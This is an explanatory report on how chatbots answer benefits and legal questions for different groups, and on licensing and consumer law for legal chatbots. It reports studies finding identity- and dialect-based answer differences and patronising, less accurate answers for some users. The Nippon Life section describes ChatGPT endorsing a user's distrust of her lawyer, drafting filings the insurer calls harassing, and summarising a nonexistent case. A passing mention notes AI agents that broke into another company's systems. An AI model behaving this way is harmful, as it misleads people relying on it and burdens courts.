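The model treats women differently on all four questions, so the sensitivity score is 100%, but the bias coefficient is zero because the differences cancel out. A woman who asks only about heating bills is still worse off, since better odds on food assistance do not help her. A high sensitivity score does not show which group is worse off. A developer could therefore make the same model look fair or alarming by publishing only one of the two numbers.

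### What the two models answered

Both models' answers varied with gender and ethnicity in every subject area. In some areas, the sensitivity score was above 50% for women compared with men and for Black users compared with white users. For non-binary users it was about 10% to 20%, but chance alone would flag about 5% of questions. On benefits, Qwen3 was much more sensitive to identity than Llama3.

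Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users than men that they were eligible for benefits.

The direction of bias in the legal answers differed between the models. Kearney and colleagues counted an answer as favourable if it said the user had a right against the other side, such as a right to refuse an employer's request to track their phone. Llama3 gave more favourable answers to women and non-binary users than to men. Qwen3's answers varied by ethnicity, and were more favourable to Black users and less favourable to users of mixed ethnicity than to white users. Across all the identity groups in the study, those that got more favourable answers from one model tended to get less favourable answers from the other (a correlation of −0.52).

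The tilts on benefits were also small. On the researchers' chart of gender and ethnicity, they are roughly 0.05 log-odds or less. If a man has an even chance of hearing "yes", a shift of −0.05 gives a woman this chance:

1 / (1 + e^0.05) = 48.75%

The difference is about 1.2 percentage points. If the man's chance is 90%, the same shift lowers the woman's by only half a point.

### How much weight these results can bear

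Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent but did not report whether they were correct, although they had the correct answers and could have checked. The correct answer to half of the benefits questions is "no". A model that answers "yes" less often to women may therefore give them more wrong "no"s where the correct answer is "yes", and fewer wrong "yes"es where it is "no". Women might even be getting the more accurate answers.

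The legal questions probably exaggerate how easily identity changes a model's answer. The researchers tried each question with different cities and kept the city that left the model most uncertain, and uncertain answers are easier to change. They chose the city separately for each model, so Llama3 and Qwen3 sometimes answered the same question about different places. This may partly explain why the two models lean in opposite directions. The benefits questions do not have this problem.

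The comparison between Black and white users is weak evidence about Americans because the vast majority of the Black people in PRISM were from Africa. Some conversations may also contradict the question that follows, as when a user describes life in Nairobi and then claims to be enrolled in a US programme.

The margins of error may also be too narrow, for two reasons. The 100 benefits answers from each conversation are not independent of one another. And when calculating the bias coefficient, the researchers dropped the adjustment for people who had several conversations, because its estimated effect was tiny and the calculation often failed to reach a solution with it.

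The biggest doubt is whether the models were reacting to identity at all, because people in different groups tend to talk about different topics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) largely repeated the experiment to find out. It used 50 questions from each subject area, three other models (the newest was Qwen3.6) and a second set of 26,521 conversations. It also recorded the answer each model gave instead of the underlying probability.

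Differences between groups were again small. For benefits, 29 of the 48 comparisons were significant. In those, the two groups that differed most were 2.22 percentage points apart on average, and 4.86 points at most. For legal questions, 19 comparisons were significant, with an average gap of 0.66 points and a maximum of 1.30. These figures overstate the typical gap because they leave out the non-significant comparisons and use the two most distant groups in each of the others.

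Answers varied far more between individual conversations than between groups. Outside the salary questions, the share of favourable answers differed by up to 50 percentage points from one conversation to another, and the topic was generally the best predictor. Models were more likely to say that someone qualified for benefits after a chat about job hunting or writing emails, and less likely after one about luxuries. The benefits questions are supposed to contain all the relevant facts, so the earlier chat should not change the answer, although one could defend the effect as common sense because a person planning an expensive holiday may not be poor.

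But topic explains only part of the group differences. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their regressions, the influence of demographic characteristics fell by only about 15%. Their other evidence against the idea that models react to users' identity is that models are bad at guessing it. They asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, to infer seven characteristics from each PRISM conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

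### Names, dialect and stated identity

Conversation history is only one possible sign of identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four signs to see whether they led to the same conclusions about a model. They started with 501 of the Oxford questions, covering health, salaries and law but not benefits, and expanded them to 14,440 by varying details such as the city. Combining these with many versions of each sign produced 14.8 million prompts. They tested Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

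In one version, the prompt included a note that the user's name was, for example, Tyrone. In another, the note stated the user's race or gender directly. A third version put an earlier conversation before the question, as the Oxford researchers had done, but used only conversations with people based in the United States. In the fourth, GPT-5 nano translated the questions into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, changing "I have had" to "I done had", for example. A native speaker checked the translations.

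The four signs gave conflicting verdicts. With three subjects and three models, there were nine combinations to check. In eight of the nine, at least one sign indicated that the model favoured Black users while another indicated that it favoured white users, and the margins of error did not overlap. The same happened in eight of nine for gender. A researcher who used only one sign would have disagreed with the majority of signs 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. (The majority is not necessarily right either.)

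The legal gaps in GPT-5.2 were again small. It answered "yes", meaning that the treatment the user described was illegal, to roughly a third of the questions. Depending on how the prompt signalled race, the "yes" rate for Black users was between 1.4 percentage points lower and 0.8 points higher than for white users (4.1% lower to 2.4% higher in relative terms). The type of signal made a bigger difference than the group. In a smaller repeat run, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to between 27% and 38% of legal questions, depending on how, or whether, the prompt signalled identity.

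When chatbots had users' names and earlier conversations, Black and white users got nearly the same answers on average. This weakens the Oxford result for ethnicity, because the conversations came only from people in the United States, which avoids confusing being Black with being from Africa. Tonneau and colleagues also reduced differences in topic by matching conversations from one of their two sources on the opening message. But they used only 50 sets of conversations from each source, so they could have missed a pattern that appears only in some kinds of chat.

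They also asked each model to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, about 10% of the time from dialect and about 0.2% of the time from an earlier conversation. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. A model can therefore treat dialect speakers differently because of the wording alone.

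Dialect is the most worrying of the four signs for people who need help with a legal problem, because they can leave out their race and choose what to mention about their lives, but the way they write the question may still reveal their dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models described African Americans in positive terms when a prompt named their race but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it. The paper also cites an estimate that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some major training datasets, so models have few examples to learn from.

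*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) also compares signs of a user's identity and, unlike the work above, covers benefits. The study put Oxford questions on all five subjects, along with three other kinds of task, to seven models. The models told non-binary users more often that they could receive benefits, the reverse of the Oxford result. This happened mostly when the prompt stated the user's gender, which a model may treat as a request for a tailored answer. Across all the tasks, stating an identity in the user's own message produced significant differences in 20 of 24 comparisons. Real conversations did so in nine, and names in the background instructions in one. The study used only five conversations per group, so it does not overturn the Oxford finding, but it makes the direction of that finding hard to rely on.

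### A divorce under Czech law

The gaps can be much larger when a model has to judge a whole situation and not just answer "yes" or "no". *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by asking how Czech law would divide a divorcing couple's time with their children. In one version the parents were called Adam and Eve, and in the other Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers then gave one parent one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, depression or violence towards the other parent, and ran each combination 20 times.

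The fairer measure is how much the gap between the parents grows when names replace the neutral labels. Comparing Adam with Eve directly would be misleading because Eve, like Parent2, took the parental leave and earns less. The table gives the average share of time for the parent with the problem, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Gap added by the names |
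|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | about 15 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | about 5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | about 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | none |

On this measure, Llama 3.3 shows no gender bias on average, although it gave Eve more parenting time than Adam. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a large bias. It gave Adam 27% of the parenting time when he had been violent towards Eve, but gave Eve 68% when she had been violent towards him. With neutral labels instead of names, it gave the violent parent about 30%, whichever parent that was.

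Some of this may be confusion about the facts. When Eve had repeatedly hurt the children, Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave her an average of 67% of the time with them, but its answers varied greatly between runs. The model may sometimes have mistaken Adam for the violent parent. That would also reflect a stereotype, but it would be a different fault from favouring a mother it had correctly identified as violent. The study is preliminary and includes no significance tests, and the four models it tested are all either small and fast or older.

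It also raises a problem of definition. Czech custody law is neutral between mothers and fathers, but in 2024 courts gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5% of cases, so a model that predicts more time for Eve might be predicting their decisions correctly. An accurate forecast is useful to a father deciding whether to go to court, even if the courts are unfair. But the researchers had told the models to apply Czech law, and a statement of the law should not change with the parent's name. A chatbot would have to make clear whether it is stating the law or predicting what a court will decide.

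### Who gets the less accurate answers

Someone who needs food assistance needs a correct answer above all. Haq and Saldías summarise an experiment in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured the accuracy of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 for different groups of users. The experiment placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. All three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. The models also withheld information from these users more often and were more likely to take a patronising tone.

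If the same happened with benefits questions, it would hurt many of the people who most need a correct answer. It might, since English proficiency is one of the two characteristics that Kimi K2.6 could infer from ordinary conversations. But the study that found this effect used models that are now old, and few people introduce themselves with a biography. When Neplenbroek and colleagues used real conversations, education and English proficiency were among the characteristics that made the least difference to answers. They measured consistency, however, so the two results do not strictly conflict.

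A model can also slant its answers the same way for every user. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable to 26 models and 500 people. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs and how long a typical police traffic stop should take. The models' answers broadly tracked people's, but were more favourable to the government and to corporations. They were also closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and in need of more research. A matched-prompt test would miss such a slant because every user gets the same answer.

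### What holds up for benefits questions

A second experiment, with other models, also found that models answer identical benefits questions somewhat differently for different groups. The gaps are usually a few percentage points or less. The invented example of 10,000 eligible askers had a four-point gap between its two groups. That is close to the largest gap Neplenbroek and colleagues found for benefits, so the example is better read as a bad case than a typical one. The comparison also assumes that a lower rate of "yes" means more false "no"s, which nobody has shown.

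The evidence that chatbots specifically disadvantage women on benefits is much weaker. It comes mainly from two models in one experiment, where the effects were tiny and accuracy was not measured. Further tests would be more convincing if they used new questions, because all four matched-prompt experiments on yes-or-no legal or benefits questions drew on the Oxford set, and any flaw in those questions affects all four. The Medicare question, for example, asks whether "anything" might disqualify a US citizen under 65, which a careful adviser would not answer in one word.

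The effect of earlier conversation is larger and better supported. Someone who has been chatting about holidays can reduce it by asking about benefits in a new conversation, provided the chatbot does not carry over saved details. Telling the model not to base its advice on any characteristics of the user is less promising, because it helped only with political questions when Neplenbroek and colleagues tried it.

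None of these four experiments tested a model released in late 2026. The more recent study by Patel and colleagues, from September, does not vary who is asking. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), from November, does vary who is asking, but in conversations about eating disorders. Its review of earlier work still describes the evidence on subtle signs of identity as mixed.

The experiments also differ from ordinary use, and the difference could matter more with newer models. They required a one-word answer or a single number, and the tests of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.6 switched off the models' reasoning before they reply. A model that works through the SNAP calculation line by line may be less affected by an earlier chat about luxury hotels. But it may also use that chat to guess at income the parent never mentioned.

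## Legal information, legal advice and the licence to practise law

In most of the United States, anyone may tell a tenant what eviction law says, but generally only a licensed lawyer may tell the tenant what to do. Legal information is a general statement of what the law says, while legal advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends what to do. Giving legal advice or representing another person without the required licence is the unauthorized practice of law.

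In a March 2026 ruling, the federal judge Lewis Kaplan wrote that New York's rules on practising law without a licence restrict only advice to a specific person about that person's own legal problem (reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law*, 2026). A group without a licence may publish a guide to answering a lawsuit, including when to raise each defence, but it may not tell a particular defendant which defences to use. Illinois defines the practice of law more broadly. Its Supreme Court's definition, quoted in a complaint by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), includes preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law.

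### Five answers about one eviction

Suppose a tenant in New York falls behind on the rent. The landlord delivers a written demand for the money on March 3 and starts an eviction case on March 12. State law requires such a demand to give at least 14 days' notice, so the landlord has sued too early. The tenant describes this to a chatbot and asks for help. The table sorts five possible answers by Kaplan's test, which he applied to human volunteers, not software.

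| What the chatbot does | What the tenant reads | Information or advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the statute | The landlord must demand the rent in writing with at least 14 days' notice. | Information |
| Explains the statute | The 14 days have to pass before the landlord goes to court. | Information |
| States a general rule for action | Tenants whose landlords sued too early should raise this as a defence. | Information in a published guide, uncertain in a private reply |
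| Applies the rule to the dates | Your landlord waited only nine days, so you should raise this defence. | Advice |
| Drafts the tenant's reply to the court | A completed form, ready to sign | Advice, and preparation of court papers |

The chatbot clearly moves from legal information to legal advice when it counts the days between March 3 and March 12. The tenant could do the same sum with the published rule, but good advice takes more than that. The landlord may be able to serve a proper demand and sue again, so the defence might only delay the landlord. A tenant who could pay the arrears might do better to negotiate, and a lawyer would ask about that before recommending anything.

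A general chatbot has trouble giving legal information without also giving legal advice, because people include their own facts in their questions. If a tenant asks whether a landlord who waited nine days has broken the rules, even a one-word answer applies the law to the tenant's case.

Questions about benefits have the same structure. Telling the parent of two in the SNAP example to expect about $435 a month applies legal rules to one family. But benefits programmes let non-lawyers do more. SNAP applicants can bring a friend to speak for them at an appeal hearing, and the Social Security Administration accepts non-lawyers as representatives. The licensing rules are therefore likely to matter less for a chatbot that estimates food assistance than for one that helps with an eviction.

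### What the ban protects

The ban is meant to protect clients from ignorant or dishonest advisers, and courts from the people those advisers mislead. To get a licence, lawyers must study law, pass examinations and show good character. Without these requirements, according to Kaplan, an adviser might harm a client's case through incompetence, act despite a conflict of interest, or encourage the client to mislead the court.

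State authorities and courts enforce the ban. In New York, giving unlicensed advice is a crime punishable by up to four years in jail, according to the Institute for Justice's *Upsolve v. Letitia James*. Illinois treats unlicensed practice as contempt of court, and federal courts can discipline non-lawyers who practise before them. Other laws can apply to the same products. For example, the Federal Trade Commission used consumer law against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

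Licensing rules control who may give legal advice, not whether the advice is correct. The plaintiffs in Kaplan's case argued that their volunteers would give reliable advice. Kaplan called this "beside the point" because the law applies to the general activity, regardless of how well one group performs it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that was right 99% of the time would still be unlicensed. The Illinois complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT has passed the Uniform Bar Examination with a score of 297.

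A chatbot can give a wrong answer without breaking the licensing rules. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly answered that landlords need not accept rental assistance, but this was a general statement of the law, and giving one does not require a licence. The rules also do not cover differences between the answers that different groups receive, so a chatbot could give men better legal information than women without breaking them.

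### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A lawsuit in Chicago is among the first to accuse the maker of a general chatbot of practising law without a licence. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America filed the complaint on March 4, 2026. Most of the public account comes from that complaint, which gives only the insurer's side.

Graciela Dela Torre had long-term disability insurance through her employer. The insurer approved her claim in 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021, when it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. She received a payment, gave up all claims related to the policy and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring the case again.

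A year later, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she believed the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He disagreed, and reminded her that she had signed away her claims and could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which argued that the lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

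The judge refused to reopen the case in February 2025, holding that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". After the motion to reopen, Dela Torre filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. She also started a second lawsuit against two other companies, added the insurer to it in March 2025, and filed 44 motions and similar papers there. The insurer attributes all of these filings to ChatGPT. One filing cited a 2013 decision, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, that does not exist under that citation. ChatGPT produced a summary of the decision when the insurer's side asked about it.

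Nippon Life Insurance Company of America makes three claims against OpenAI:

1. OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement. For this claim, the insurer must show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intentionally caused the breach.
2. OpenAI helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process, by drafting papers that she filed to harass the insurer and not to win anything a court could grant.
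3. OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence.

The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to use. OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judges in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also argued that a system that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require.

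The insurer replied that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool, and that OpenAI knew about the settlement because it monitors chats. It also pointed out that OpenAI, in its report on AI agents that broke into another company's systems, described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for promoting ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while calling it a mere text predictor. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a printed form book can also help people in court without knowing anything.

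The insurer's own dates weaken its claim about the contract. Dela Torre told her lawyer on January 3, 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and she started using ChatGPT for legal help around January 7. ChatGPT may have made the breach much easier, but she already had the idea. The timing matters less to the licensing claim, which depends on whether OpenAI practised law when ChatGPT wrote her court papers.

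For that claim, the insurer relied on the Illinois Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s and bars unlicensed persons from practising law. It did not use the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which bars corporations from providing legal services to customers and which Kalish calls "the obvious fit". OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person would seem weaker under a law aimed at companies, because OpenAI is one.

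The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish's article appeared, with no decision on whether ChatGPT had practised law.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the insurer should have treated ChatGPT as a defective product. On this view, OpenAI could foresee that people in lawsuits would rely on ChatGPT, and could have built it to refuse to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's case. A court hearing that claim would not have to decide whether software can practise law. But a chatbot with that restriction could not apply the law to a user's facts, even to tell the New York tenant that nine days is less than fourteen.

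### Whether to loosen the rules

The main constitutional challenge to the ban comes from Upsolve, a US non-profit that wants to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to give people sued over debts free advice on how to fill in the court's answer form. In 2022 a federal judge stopped New York from enforcing its rules against the project because they probably violated the right to free speech.

The Second Circuit cancelled that order in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). The appeals court agreed that the rules restrict speech, but held that they do so regardless of the message, so they have to meet only a moderate standard. They must serve an important public interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. Kaplan applied that standard in March 2026 and ruled for New York. According to Shapiro's *Amicus Brief* for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that supports Upsolve,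 the Supreme Court has declined to review the case, which is now back at the Second Circuit. The court has to consider whether New York needs evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone.

The argument for looser rules starts from the shortage of lawyers. Most state civil cases involve someone without a lawyer, and people in that position often have no other help, so banning imperfect help leaves them worse off. How often this is true depends on three further premises.

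One is that the person has nobody else to ask. Dela Torre had a lawyer, who told her correctly that the case was over, but she trusted ChatGPT instead. A chatbot that helps people without lawyers can also lead people with good lawyers to disregard their advice.

The argument also assumes that imperfect help is better than none, and the evidence for that so far is mixed. Chatbot suggestions made caseworkers more accurate on hard food assistance questions, but federal complaints with signs of AI did no better in court than others. Kaplan's ruling in Upsolve's case doesn't settle the question, because he had no evidence of how well its volunteers perform.

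Finally, the ban must be what prevents people from getting help. For Upsolve it clearly is, since a volunteer who tells a defendant which box to tick risks jail. But it has hardly stopped general chatbots, which anyone can ask the same question. The ban now restricts a cautious non-profit with trained volunteers more than it restricts a chatbot with a vast number of users, which seems hard to defend whichever side is right about the other points.

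*Upsolve v. James*, a brief from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that lawyers historically promoted these restrictions to limit competition. But Kalish describes an 1841 Illinois case in which the court justified the licence as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", decades before lawyers began to worry about competition from corporations. The restrictions may also protect clients even if the lawyers who supported them profit.

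Defenders of the ban argue that bad advice does serious harm, that clients cannot recognise it in time, and that licensing screens out the worst advisers. The first two points are strong, for the same reasons that questions about law are high-stakes. Screening works less well for software, because a chatbot can pass an examination but has no character to assess and no career that a regulator can threaten to end. The idea that an identifiable person should answer for the advice still applies to chatbots.

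Defenders of the ban also need to show that lighter requirements would protect people less. Kaplan accepted that New York could require targeted training instead of a full licence. The state already exempts people who have completed two semesters of law school and work in an approved programme under a lawyer. But under the moderate standard New York did not have to choose the lightest rule that would work, so the ruling shows that the ban is lawful but does not settle whether it is wise. Advocates for low-income consumers took opposing sides in the case, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*.

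Some regulators have looked for a compromise. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved companies could offer legal services that the ordinary rules forbid. The companies had to report data on their services and on complaints. Their reports provide evidence about harm that a ban would not, but complaints miss mistakes that clients never discover.

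England, by contrast, requires a licence only for certain activities, such as conducting litigation, and not for most legal advice. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The client must approve each step, the system does not suggest case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for its work. The service is narrow and helps creditors, whereas Upsolve wants to help the people whom creditors sue.

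New York's Senate Bill 7263, by contrast, would, as introduced in 2025, make a company liable for damages if its chatbot gave a substantive answer that would be unauthorized practice of law coming from a human. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be enough to avoid liability. Because users would sue over actual losses, accuracy would matter more than it does under the present ban on unauthorized practice. But a company could also avoid the risk by refusing every question about a user's own case.

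### What developers' policies allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict legal advice in their usage policies. In October 2025 OpenAI barred the use of its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering legal questions. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, denied this, saying that "model behavior remains unchanged", according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air*. The law firm Baker Donelson concluded in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask for legal advice and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability.

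OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbids building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A company that builds an eviction chatbot on OpenAI's models has to follow this rule. The rule does not seem to apply to a tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own eviction, because the tenant is not offering a tool to others. The policy also prohibits automating high-stakes legal, housing and government-service actions without human review.

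Anthropic's *Usage Policy* counts advising people on their legal rights or on what to do in a specific matter as legal advice, along with preparing legal documents for them to sign or file. A qualified person must review such advice before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and must remain responsible for its accuracy. The recipient must also know that AI produced it. Explaining what a law says is exempt unless the answer applies that law to the individual's circumstances. The policy is less clear about a tenant who asks Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, directly, because the tenant is both the user who must follow the policy and the person who relies on the answer.

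Both policies would generally allow the company's eviction chatbot to quote and explain the 14-day rule, but would require a professional's involvement before it applied the rule to the tenant's dates or drafted a reply. The results could differ in England, where most legal advice does not need a licence. OpenAI's restriction applies only to advice that needs one, while Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer either way. Neither policy sets a minimum accuracy for legal answers or requires a company to check that different groups get the same answers.

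Anthropic's policy also covers systems that determine whether someone gets public benefits. Where the law permits, a system may grant or continue a benefit in full without human review, but a qualified person must review a refusal, a cut or a partial award. The review requirement therefore applies to decisions where a mistake would hurt the applicant. It may not protect someone who asks a chatbot whether to apply and is wrongly told no, because an informal answer may not count as determining eligibility.

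## Consumer law: advertising claims, disclaimers and careless answers

Consumer law applies to every seller, whereas licensing law restricts who may give legal advice, however good the advice is. In the United States, consumer law mostly concerns what sellers claim about their products. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce section 5, so someone who loses money because of a chatbot cannot sue under it, but may be able to sue under a state consumer statute.

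### Deception, evidence and unfairness

The FTC set out three elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement. The company must have made a claim, left something out or engaged in some other practice. The claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

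An advertising claim can be implied. The name "Benefits Checker" implies that an app can check benefits, even if its advertising never mentions accuracy. The FTC judges advertising aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view. An advertisement for people sued over debts therefore has to be clear to someone who has never seen a court form, even if a lawyer would have understood its limits. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was misled.

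Substantiation is the evidence a seller must hold before making a factual claim. If an advertisement claims a level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", the seller needs that proof. Otherwise the seller needs a "reasonable basis", which according to the FTC depends on factors such as the type of claim, the consequences if it is false and the cost of getting evidence. A false claim about benefits answers can cost a family thousands of dollars, and testing is affordable, since the researchers who ran the caseworker experiment built their own benchmark, so a court would probably expect a good deal of evidence.

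The FTC can treat a practice as unfair even if the company made no claims, but it must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

### Three claims a seller might make

"AI lawyer" is the most ambitious claim, because people expect a lawyer to ask about their circumstances, notice a missed deadline and warn them against a bad idea. A seller who uses the phrase needs evidence that the product does these things, and a high score on a bar exam would not be enough.

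Even a modest-sounding claim like "accurate benefits answers" needs evidence that matches the way people use the product. Nava's chatbot for caseworkers did worse in free text than on multiple-choice questions, so its multiple-choice score would not support an advertisement aimed at people who type their own questions. The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the model had been trained on academic writing, and its accuracy on general text was 53%.

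The claim that a chatbot "treats everyone equally" can mean that the same question gets the same answer whoever asks it, or that every group gets equally accurate answers. When a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A company could not safely rely on a bias coefficient of zero to support this claim, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot.

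### The DoNotPay case

DoNotPay sold a subscription for $36 every two months and advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the advertising led customers to expect that they could "sue anyone" at the press of a button, write "ironclad" letters demanding payment, and produce divorce settlements and other documents tailored to their needs. The website also displayed praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the praise came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own work.

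The product asked for very little information. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe it in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited questions, but answered all of them with the same irrelevant message about changing profile settings. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court case could be expensive. Some subscribers complained that the service ignored important legal issues and produced documents they could not use.

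DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of most of its legal features, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so. The service used ChatGPT and other software, none of it trained on a complete and current collection of US law. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC alleged that it did not do this.

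DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order by five votes to none in January 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company had to pay $193,000, about what 890 people would pay for a year's subscription at $36 every two months. It also had to email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 to tell them that the FTC considered some of the advertising false or unsupported, and that DoNotPay had agreed to change it. The required email does not include advice to have old contracts or letters checked, although a faulty divorce settlement could still do harm years later.

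The order bars DoNotPay for 20 years from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer, or any other professional, unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence". It defines this as tests, research or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have done the work objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as accurate. Before making such a claim about eviction advice, DoNotPay would presumably need lawyers who know eviction law to check the answers.

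The case is a useful guide to what the FTC expects, but it is not a precedent, because no judge ruled on the allegations. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, noted in March that none of the AI consumer cases it had counted appeared to have been decided on the merits.

### Promising less

DoNotPay could comply with the order by dropping its claims and continuing to sell the same untested software. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to prevent this. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear warnings that the legal advice might be wrong, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after release. The FTC declined in its replies, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), saying that the order dealt sufficiently with the company's claims "without specifically mandating testing and auditing".

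A company therefore needs evidence only for what it claims, so one that makes modest claims needs little. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, defended this approach in a statement printed with the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). He wrote that the agency holds AI companies to the same standard of honesty as everyone else, and that Congress has not authorised it to regulate AI as such. He also doubted that the public would benefit from enforcing lawyers' monopoly against a system that is accurate, or one that is weaker but honestly advertised. His position is reasonable on access to legal help, but modest advertising doesn't protect a parent who is wrongly told they don't qualify for a benefit and so never applies.

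An unfairness claim could fill this gap because it does not require an advertised promise. In 2023 the FTC brought one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had made customers no such promise. The company's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and among other failings, it had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

Whether the FTC could treat a benefits chatbot as unfair depends largely on which practice it challenges. In the earlier illustrative example, the chatbot's wrong answers cost users $432,000, half of what they would have lost without it. Offering the chatbot would pass the unfairness test because its benefits outweigh the harm, but offering it without checking the answers might not. If a few weeks of checking could halve the error rate, skipping it would cost users $216,000 and bring them no obvious benefit. The company would reply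 that users could have avoided the loss by asking the agency, which is true of some of them.

The present FTC seems unlikely to take this approach. The agency had accused Rytr of an unfair practice because its AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, even though the tool also had honest uses. It later cancelled the resulting order because the order "unduly burdened AI innovation", according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*.

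### State suits against OpenAI

Every US state has a consumer protection statute. Most prohibit deceptive practices in general terms, so they can apply to chatbots without mentioning them. Attorneys general enforce these statutes, and in many states consumers can sue too.

In 2024 Texas settled an early AI case under such a statute with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied.

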